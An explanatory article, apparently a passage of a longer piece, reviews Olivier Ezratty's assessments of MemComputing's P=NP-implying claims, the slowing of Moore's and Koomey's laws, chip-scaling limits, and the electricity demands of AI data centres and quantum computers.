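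Ten years later, manufacturers are overcoming the production problem. TetraMem, a Californian company, announced in May 2026 that its memristor chip, made on an ordinary 22-nanometre line at TSMC, had passed its first tests. The company planned to ship evaluation kits to developers in the second half of the year, so the chip is not yet a mass product.

Some calculations also fit the grid poorly. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency* describes a research chip with ten NPUs, one of which handles only depthwise convolution. In this operation, common in small image networks, each filter processes a single channel of the image. With 64 channels and a 3×3 filter for each, an ordinary grid would need 576 rows and 64 columns, or 36,864 positions, of which only 576 would hold a weight. The designers therefore gave the operation its own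 grid, though Tom's Hardware treats the chip's performance as an open question.

### What MemComputing promised

MemComputing, an American startup founded in 2016, promised much more than lower energy use. Its founders were the entrepreneur John Beane and the physicists Massimiliano Di Ventra and Fabio Traversa. Ezratty came across it while updating his ebooks. He had just called the Cerebras processor a gem, but he had deep doubts about MemComputing and wanted to check the science.

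The startup's claim concerns how computing time grows with the size of a problem. A problem belongs to the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It belongs to NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP. An example is subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to a given target. The number of possible selections grows from 64 for six numbers to about 10^30 for a hundred.

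MemComputing proposed the self-organizing logic gate. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The self-organizing version also runs backwards, so fixing its output at 1 makes both inputs settle at 1. A multiplication circuit built from many such gates should settle on 3 and 5 when its product is fixed at 15. The founders claimed that such circuits solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time and speed up machine learning 10,000-fold. They also reported that a Linux server took 60 seconds to solve an optimisation problem that others considered intractable.

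Ezratty compared MemComputing's method with the Digital Annealer, a conventional silicon chip that Fujitsu developed with the University of Toronto for optimisation problems such as screening molecules. It has 1,024 blocks, each of which updates one bit and stores its 16-bit weights beside the logic. Annealing means flipping bits, keeping the flips that improve the solution, and sometimes accepting a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Ezratty thought the two methods looked fairly similar, and since Fujitsu was apparently getting results, he counted this in MemComputing's favour. It suggests that a manufacturer could build such a chip. But annealing only looks for good solutions, and a working annealer is no evidence that anyone can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time.

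### Ezratty's check

His first doubt was about hardware. MemComputing had not built even a prototype of its chip, and offered its method as cloud software running on ordinary processors. *Hardware implementation of digital memcomputing on small-size FPGAs* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later supported his point by presenting its implementation as the first hardware version of the digital design. The founders had, however, built a different, analogue machine in 2014.

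If software on an ordinary computer can emulate the gates and still solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, then P equals NP, contrary to what most complexity theorists expect. Ezratty presents this as an indirect consequence, but the founders had already discussed it in *Polynomial-time solution of prime factorization and NP-hard problems with digital memcomputing machines* (2015). Traversa and Di Ventra concede there that they have not settled the question, but find "strong support" for NP = P in the way their simulations scale. Di Ventra maintained both parts of the argument in 2022, writing in *MemComputing vs. Quantum Computing* that software can emulate the machines efficiently, and in *MemComputing*, an article for *Physics Today*, that such systems can efficiently solve difficult optimisation problems.

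The question was still open in late November 2026. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, writes that most researchers believe the two classes differ but nobody has proved it since 1971 (Ezratty gives 1972). Three days later, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, still described a solution as a future possibility.

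Ezratty then collected objections from specialists. Ken Steiglitz, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that a conventional computer can simulate any classical analogue device with only polynomially more resources. MemComputing's claim would then again imply P = NP, unless this long-standing thesis about computation is false. The argument does not identify a fault in the machine itself. Vergis, Steiglitz and Dickinson had put forward the same thesis decades earlier in *The Complexity of Analog Computation*, which is probably the 1986 work that Ezratty mentions.

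Two other critics did identify a fault, in the analogue machine. Traversa, Ramella and colleagues (2014), in *Memcomputing NP-complete problems in polynomial time using polynomial resources and collective states*, solved subset sum with waves. Each number sets the frequency of one signal, and the circuit multiplies the signals together. For two numbers a and b, this gives

(1 + e^(iat)) × (1 + e^(ibt)) = 1 + e^(iat) + e^(ibt) + e^(i(a+b)t)

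The result contains one wave for each possible selection (neither number, a, b, or both), and each wave's frequency is the sum of the numbers selected. Measuring the signal's strength at a given frequency shows whether that sum is possible. With the six numbers 130, −130, −146, −166, −44 and 118, the machine returned 1.94 for a target of 74. Two selections add up to 74: 118 with −44, and the same pair with 130 and −130.

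To limit the energy, every cell also halves the signal, so with n numbers each selection receives only 1/2^n of the full strength. That was about 15 millivolts in the six-cell machine and would be about a billionth of a volt with 30 numbers. Aaronson raises this problem in his post *Memrefuting*, along with a second one about time. At its base frequency of 100 hertz, the machine needs only a hundredth of a second whatever the size of the problem, but a number with 60 binary digits would then need a signal of about 10^20 hertz, a gamma-ray frequency. Lowering the base frequency makes the run longer by the same factor. Ezratty summarizes both problems as noise in the circuits, and dates the post to 2017, although Aaronson wrote it in 2015.

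Markov (2014), in *A review of "Memcomputing NP-complete problems in polynomial time using polynomial resources"*, found the results for four to six numbers credible. He objected that the founders had left the final measurement, which hides the exponential cost, out of their accounts of time and energy. Ezratty reports this objection correctly, and *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021), another critique, agrees that the measurement takes exponential time.

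Ezratty quotes the founders' answer on noise. They accepted that noise would ultimately limit the machine and that a larger one would need error correction. But they calculated that weak white noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies, would do no harm, because the signal-to-noise ratio falls only in proportion to the number of cells. Their calculation covers noise that enters at the cells and shrinks along with the signal, but not noise in the voltmeter that must detect that billionth of a volt.

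Ezratty missed that Aaronson and Markov were criticizing an earlier analogue machine, which encoded answers in frequencies. The startup was selling cloud software that simulated later digital gates, which do not use that encoding. Traversa and colleagues themselves calculated that the time needed to simulate the analogue machine, including its measurement, grows exponentially with the number of digits. Steiglitz's argument applies to both designs.

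David Herrera Martí, a researcher at Atos Quantum in Grenoble, raised the last objection, and Ezratty's article is the only record of it. He argued that one has to start a complex system near the solution to steer it to its best state, and that finding that starting point could use up part of the time saved.

Ezratty admitted that the science was beyond him. He concluded that the approach apparently does not scale, but told readers that they might prefer to doubt the skeptics. He also declined to call the company a fraud like Theranos, the blood-testing startup, because its founders were experienced researchers, some of their papers had passed peer review, and it did not seem to have raised much money. He thought that even if the method failed, it might inspire one that worked.

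A non-specialist could not have taken the matter much further. Reading the literature was enough to establish that there was no chip and what the claim would imply. A closer reading would have shown that two of the four objections concerned the older machine. But reading alone could not establish how the digital equations behave on problems nobody had yet tried.

### Experiments since 2019

Di Ventra and his co-authors have since published tests of the digital design, mostly on the 3-SAT problem. The solver must find true and false values that satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition has three variables, such as "a or b or not c". Bearden, Pei and Di Ventra (2020), in *Efficient Solution of Boolean Satisfiability Problems with Digital MemComputing*, built hard examples around solutions they had chosen in advance. In simulation, the solving time appeared to grow only polynomially.

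In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues programmed a cheap FPGA board to solve 3-SAT problems with 10 to 90 variables, and it solved all ten problems at each of five sizes. It was 10 to 100 times as fast as a Python program running the same equations, but they did not compare it with a good conventional 3-SAT solver, which would solve 90-variable problems easily. On the harder type of problem, the time grew roughly as the number of variables to the power of 2.8. That is an increase of about 470 times from 10 to 90 variables, which is also what an exponential curve that doubles every nine variables would give. Five sizes in so narrow a range are not enough to distinguish polynomial from exponential growth reliably.

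*On the solvable-unsolvable transition due to noise-induced chaos in digital memcomputing* (Nguyen, Chetaille and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations of a digital memcomputing machine solving 1,000-variable problems of an easier type, with random noise added. The machine solved every problem at low noise and none at high noise, and the change from success to failure became sharper as the number of variables increased. The digital design therefore tolerates some noise, but nobody has measured how much a large physical machine would produce.

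The same simulations weaken Herrera Martí's objection. Every variable began at zero, halfway between true and false, so the machine had no head start towards the solution. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the equations also have no false resting points where the system could get stuck. But on the hardest problems, the system could still take exponential time to reach the right one.

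## Moore's law and electricity use, judged from trends and estimates

MemComputing's case relied on extrapolating a curve beyond the problems its founders had tested. Forecasts of computing power and electricity use also rely on extrapolation. Ezratty took most of his growth rates from other people, but in 2016 he also collected a small dataset himself.

### Ezratty's test of Moore's law

In the eighth article of his 2016 series, Ezratty objected that people treat Moore's law as permanent and apply it to everything from network speeds to genome sequencing. He thought supercomputers were poor evidence because their builders make one copy with an almost unlimited budget, so he looked at consumer products. He compared an Asus laptop from 2006 with another on sale in 2016, and the first iPhone, from June 2007, with the iPhone 6S of September 2015.

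Doubling every two years multiplies a quantity by 32 in ten years and by 16 in eight. The doubling time for a measured gain is the number of years divided by the base-2 logarithm of the gain. The laptop's processor became 3.7 times as fast in ten years, so its doubling time is 10 / 1.89, or about 5.3 years.

| | Years | Gain | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop processor | 10 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
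| Laptop graphics | 10 | 12 | 2.8 |
| Laptop Wi-Fi | 10 | 24 | 2.2 |
| iPhone processor | 8 | 18 | 1.9 |
| iPhone mobile data | 8 | 781 | 0.8 |

Ezratty concluded that everything except mobile data was far from doubling every two years. But the iPhone's processor improved 18-fold, more than the 16-fold required, and the laptop's Wi-Fi came close. Mobile data is a weaker exception than the iPhone's processor because, as he admits, its factor of 781 is theoretical, and it is so large partly because Apple had left 3G out of the first iPhone. The laptop result is more robust. The newer Asus actually came out in 2015, but even over nine years, processor speed doubled only every 4.8 years.

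Ezratty cites a "snail's law" by which the energy density of batteries quadruples every 20 years, and he credits longer laptop battery life to chips that use less power and switch off their idle parts. Home internet speeds rose in jumps, as when a household spent ten years at 12 megabits per second and then got fibre at 1,000, about 83 times faster. He thought Moore's law also advanced "par hoquets" (in hiccups).

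### Speed, density and energy

Moore's law is about the number of transistors, but Ezratty's test mostly measures speed. Extra transistors make a program faster only if they switch faster or the program can use more of them at once. Ezratty noted that ordinary software was hard to spread over more than four processor cores. A laptop could therefore have many more transistors than its predecessor and still run most programs only a few times as fast.

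He returned to the subject with three co-authors in *Quid après les lois de Moore et de Koomey ?* (Mazauric, Auffèves and colleagues, 2023). The paper explains that for decades a smaller transistor also needed less energy to switch, so manufacturers could raise the clock rate without overheating the chip. This relationship, known as Dennard scaling, fails at the nanometre scale, where current leaks through the transistors and longer, more complicated wiring delays the signals. This failure has slowed Koomey's law, which tracks the number of computations per joule. That number doubled about every 1.57 years until 2000, but it now grows more slowly than transistor density.

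There is also a physical limit. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, equal to Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At room temperature this is

1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules

Mazauric and colleagues calculate that switching energy would reach this limit in 2029 if it had kept halving every 1.45 years, as it did between 1994 and 2011. On that trend, a transistor's switching energy in 2023 would have been about 18 times the limit. They estimate that it was actually 10,000 to 100,000 times the limit. Even if that estimate is off by a factor of ten, the trend ended while switching energy was still far above the limit.

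### The singularity

Ezratty used his test against forecasts of a technological singularity, the point at which machines would overtake human intelligence. Believers often date it by extending Moore's law until a computer matches the brain. He pointed out that a well-known chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil had not been updated since 2006, and wondered whether progress had slowed. Neurobiologists had meanwhile raised their estimates of the brain's complexity by several orders of magnitude. Cost was another obstacle, since on one extrapolation a supercomputer as powerful as the brain would cost more than Germany's annual output.

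These are good reasons to distrust a date read off a chart, but they are much less relevant to how fast AI can improve, because developers don't train large AI models on laptops. Ezratty observed that networks had improved faster than personal computers, which helped explain why companies were moving heavy computing to the cloud. There, developers can make up for slower progress in each chip by using more chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling every five or six months. The nearly unlimited budgets that led Ezratty to set supercomputers aside made this growth possible.

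He also underestimated the depth of the networks of the time, writing that hardware allowed up to 14 layers when Microsoft researchers had presented a network with 152 in December 2015. He was more careful about software, remarking that much of digital progress comes from better algorithms and that nobody measures an equivalent of Moore's law for them.

### The 5-nanometre limit

In 2016 the most advanced chips on sale were made with a 14-nanometre process. Ezratty expected standard CMOS technology to reach its limit at around 5 nanometres, and cited a report in *The Economist* that this might happen in about twelve years. He added that this was not settled and that engineers had surprised people before.

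TSMC was mass-producing 5-nanometre chips by 2020 and began volume production of 2-nanometre chips in late 2025. These names overstate the progress, however, because they no longer correspond to any particular dimension. In a 5-nanometre process, for example, neighbouring transistor gates are about 50 nanometres apart.

Transistor counts are a better guide. They doubled every 2.2 years between Nvidia's V100 in 2017 and its A100 in 2020, which are almost the same size. The B200 of 2024 joins two large pieces of silicon, each with only 1.9 times as many transistors as the A100, so by this measure the doubling time was more than four years. Ezratty correctly predicted that progress would slow and become uneven, though it did not stop where he expected. He also warned that the price per transistor mattered as much as density. The extreme ultraviolet light used to print the smallest features was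 expensive, and the alternative, printing a layer in several passes, added steps and could spoil more chips.

### Routes beyond ordinary silicon

Ezratty listed several ways to keep improving processors if transistors stopped shrinking, and considered all of them long-term prospects. But one of them, specialised processors, was already in use, since graphics processors (GPUs) were running neural networks. He worried about the wiring of specialised processors, because artificial neurons on a flat chip connect mainly to their neighbours, while neurons in the brain connect in three dimensions. The GPUs that came to dominate AI avoided this problem by storing the network's connections as numbers in memory.

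Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, could allow faster switching. In 2011, IBM announced a graphene transistor that reached 155 gigahertz. Ezratty called the material very promising but said laboratories were struggling to make it work at a reasonable cost. One difficulty is that ordinary graphene always conducts, so a transistor made from it never switches fully off, which is tolerable in a radio amplifier but not in a processor with billions of transistors.

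Photonics replaces electrons with light. Ezratty mentioned the French startup LightOn, which was developing an optical coprocessor, and expected that once general optical processors existed, manufacturers would compete to shrink their parts from 200 nanometres to between 5 and 10. The parts cannot shrink that far, because the infrared light used in telecommunications has a wavelength of about 450 nanometres inside silicon, and a channel much narrower than that cannot confine it. LightOn later turned to language models. Optical links between servers, which Ezratty described as already in use, have been the more successful application.

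Molecular computers would calculate with organic molecules the size of DNA. Ezratty called them laboratory animals and added that nobody yet knew how fast their components would switch or how to power them. He was similarly cautious about quantum computers, writing that someone had to make them work before anyone discussed a $5 billion market.

The 2023 article adds two ways to save energy. One is to charge transistors gradually, which wastes less energy but takes longer, so the chip needs more processors working in parallel. The other is reversible computing. An ordinary NAND gate outputs 1 for three different pairs of inputs, so that output is not enough to identify the inputs. By Landauer's principle, losing this information dissipates a minimum amount of energy. A reversible computer would keep its intermediate results and run the calculation backwards to recover the energy. Mazauric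 and colleagues point out that both methods require more hardware, so a fair comparison has to count the energy and materials used to make it.

### Stacking chips, and 3D XPoint

Stacking layers of transistors increases density without making each transistor smaller. In 2016 manufacturers were building flash memory with 48 layers, and Ezratty expected about a hundred soon. He explained that they could not do the same with processors because many of a processor's transistors switch at the same time, so a stack of them would produce more heat than it could shed. Memory avoids this problem because only a small part of the chip is active at any moment.

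He suggested lowering the clock rate. Even a thousandfold cut would leave a chip far faster than the brain, whose "clock" he put at about 100 hertz. The heat from switching is proportional to the clock rate, so a thousand such layers would produce about as much heat as one layer at full speed, but they would also do only as much calculation. Stacking helps only if the slower transistors can also run at a lower voltage. His distinction between memory and logic has held up well. Flash memory now has more than 300 layers, and AI chips have stacks of memory beside a processor that is still essentially flat.

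Ezratty's hopes for 3D XPoint, a new memory from Intel and Micron, were not met. The companies said it would keep data without power, like flash, and be up to 1,000 times as fast. He thought it could go on sale in 2017 and make a large difference to AI systems that must search their data in real time. Intel launched it that year under the name Optane, but the first drives responded only about ten times as fast as flash drives. Micron withdrew in 2021 and Intel in 2022. Storage specialists writing in a white paper from the French supercomputing association Teratec (2025) call Optane a failed experiment, though they expect manufacturers to return to the idea.

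### The brain and the supercomputer

Ezratty contrasted the brain's 20 watts with supercomputers that used anything from a few kilowatts to more than a megawatt. Summit, which became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2018, had a peak of 200 petaFLOPS (200 million billion floating-point operations per second) and used 13 megawatts, as much as 650,000 brains. Its efficiency was

200 × 10^15 / (13 × 10^6) ≈ 15 billion operations per second per watt

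Teratec gives a limit of 20 to 30 megawatts for a machine that performs a billion billion operations per second. That works out to 33 to 50 billion operations per second per watt, two to three times Summit's efficiency.

Comparing power alone ignores how much work each system does, and nobody knows how to express the brain's work in floating-point operations. A rough estimate can use the 150 trillion synapses implied by Ezratty's lower figure for the cortex. If each handled one pulse per second, the brain would perform 7.5 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt, about 500 times Summit's figure but only about five times the A100's peak of 1.6 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second per watt. The assumed pulse rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the brain's advantage over a modern AI chip is much less certain than it appears from comparing 20 watts with 13 megawatts.

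### Data centres

Ezratty gives his clearest figures on electricity use in *the energetics challenges of FTQC* (2025), slides for a conference in California. He puts the use of all information and communication technology at 1,183 terawatt-hours in 2022, or 4.8% of world demand, and attributes the growth in this use to AI data centres.

Rochegonde and Buffard (2025), writing for the French think tank Ifri, estimate that the whole sector uses 9% of world electricity, nearly twice the share Ezratty gives, presumably because they count more kinds of equipment. They put data centres at 1 to 1.3% and AI at less than 0.2%. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used 1.5% in 2024 and that their consumption will more than double by 2030, as reported in Physics Today's *How much electricity does a quantum computer need?* (2026). That 1.5% is about 435 terawatt-hours, based on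 Ezratty's world total of 29,000 for 2024.

These figures allow a rough check of his claim about growth. According to Ifri's *AI, Data Centers and Energy Demand*, AI accounts for 10% of data centres' electricity use and will probably reach about 20% by 2030. If data centres' total use doubles from 435 to 870 terawatt-hours, AI's use rises from about 44 to 174, which is 30% of the increase. By this estimate, AI is a major cause of the growth but not the main one. However, the result depends heavily on Ifri's forecast, which dates from early 2025. If AI's share reached 40% instead, it would account for 70% of the increase.

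In February 2025, Ezratty also told the website Futura that the AI data centres President Macron had announced for France posed a considerable energy challenge. The scale of France's ambitions at the time supports him. That month, the Paris think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025) proposed in a policy paper that France should have 5 to 6 gigawatts of AI computing by 2028. Running continuously, this would use 44 to 53 terawatt-hours a year, about a tenth of the country's consumption and the full output of three or four large EPR nuclear reactors. The think tank also estimates that 20 gigawatts would be 16% of the world's AI capacity in 2030, which implies a total of 125 gigawatts. At full load, that would use about 1,100 terawatt-hours a year, well above what data centres of every kind would use if their consumption simply doubled.

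In early December 2026, Macron was about to announce new EPR reactors, partly to support AI. Jean-Marc Jancovici, an engineer and climate campaigner, objects in RTL's *Il n'y a pas de place pour développer l'IA* (2026) that other sectors need the electricity more.

### Whether quantum computers could relieve the demand

Ezratty's work on energy now goes mainly through the Quantum Energy Initiative, which grew out of a call to action by the physicist Alexia Auffèves. More than 700 people have signed up, and an associated working group is preparing a standard for measuring the energy a quantum computer needs to solve a given problem to a given accuracy. Ezratty writes in the Teratec white paper that the founders wanted to study energy consumption early to avoid bad surprises like those of AI and its "pharaonic" computing centres. He treats AI as a warning to quantum engineers and does not present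 quantum computers as a solution to its power demand.

His estimates explain the caution. Quantum bits, or qubits, are so sensitive to noise that a reliable machine must combine many of them into each error-corrected "logical" qubit. He estimates that a machine with a few thousand logical qubits would use anywhere from tens or hundreds of kilowatts to about 100 megawatts, depending on the technology. He calls this a ratio of 1 to 100, but it is at least 1 to several hundred. The largest supercomputers use up to 40 megawatts. He based the estimates on official and unofficial information from manufacturers. Physics Today reports that he made the comparison for demonstration and that most companies don't publish their power use.

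Energy use also depends on running time, and Ezratty notes that some useful simulations might take months. Over 90 days, a 100-kilowatt machine would use 216 megawatt-hours and a 100-megawatt machine 216,000. Dividing the work among ten identical machines would cut the time to nine days but would not save energy. Conventional computers must also prepare the calculation, correct errors and process the results, and manufacturers rarely estimate how much energy this takes.

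His position has become more specific over time. Ezratty, Auffèves and Péronnin (2023), in *quantum computing energetics, from NISQ to FTQC*, asked whether quantum computing would be an "energy hog" or an "energy saver" and left the question open. In the September version of his slides, Ezratty (2025) lists an energy advantage as a possible benefit of today's small, noisy machines, but only "energy acceptability" for large error-corrected ones. Fellous-Asiani, Emeriau and colleagues (2026), in *The energetic challenges of fault-tolerant quantum computing*, which Ezratty co-wrote, define acceptability from the user's economic standpoint. A machine could therefore use a lot of power and still be acceptable if its results were valuable enough. He published an article on the same subject with Fellous-Asiani and Emeriau in the *Annales des Mines* in July 2026.

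Scientists at the French company Quandela found that its photonic quantum computer used less energy than a conventional one for a certain algorithm, although it took longer. But a large language model has billions of weights, and loading that much ordinary data into qubits is slow. Ezratty does list machine learning among the possible applications, and suggests that quantum methods might reduce the amount of training data needed. *Energetics of Fault-Tolerant Spin-Qubit Quantum Computation* (2026) still leaves competition with conventional computers on energy as a question for later research. Ezratty also told Physics Today that research supercomputers use very little electricity compared with commercial data centres. If quantum computers remain specialised research machines, they will add little to the world's electricity demand and take over little of AI's work.
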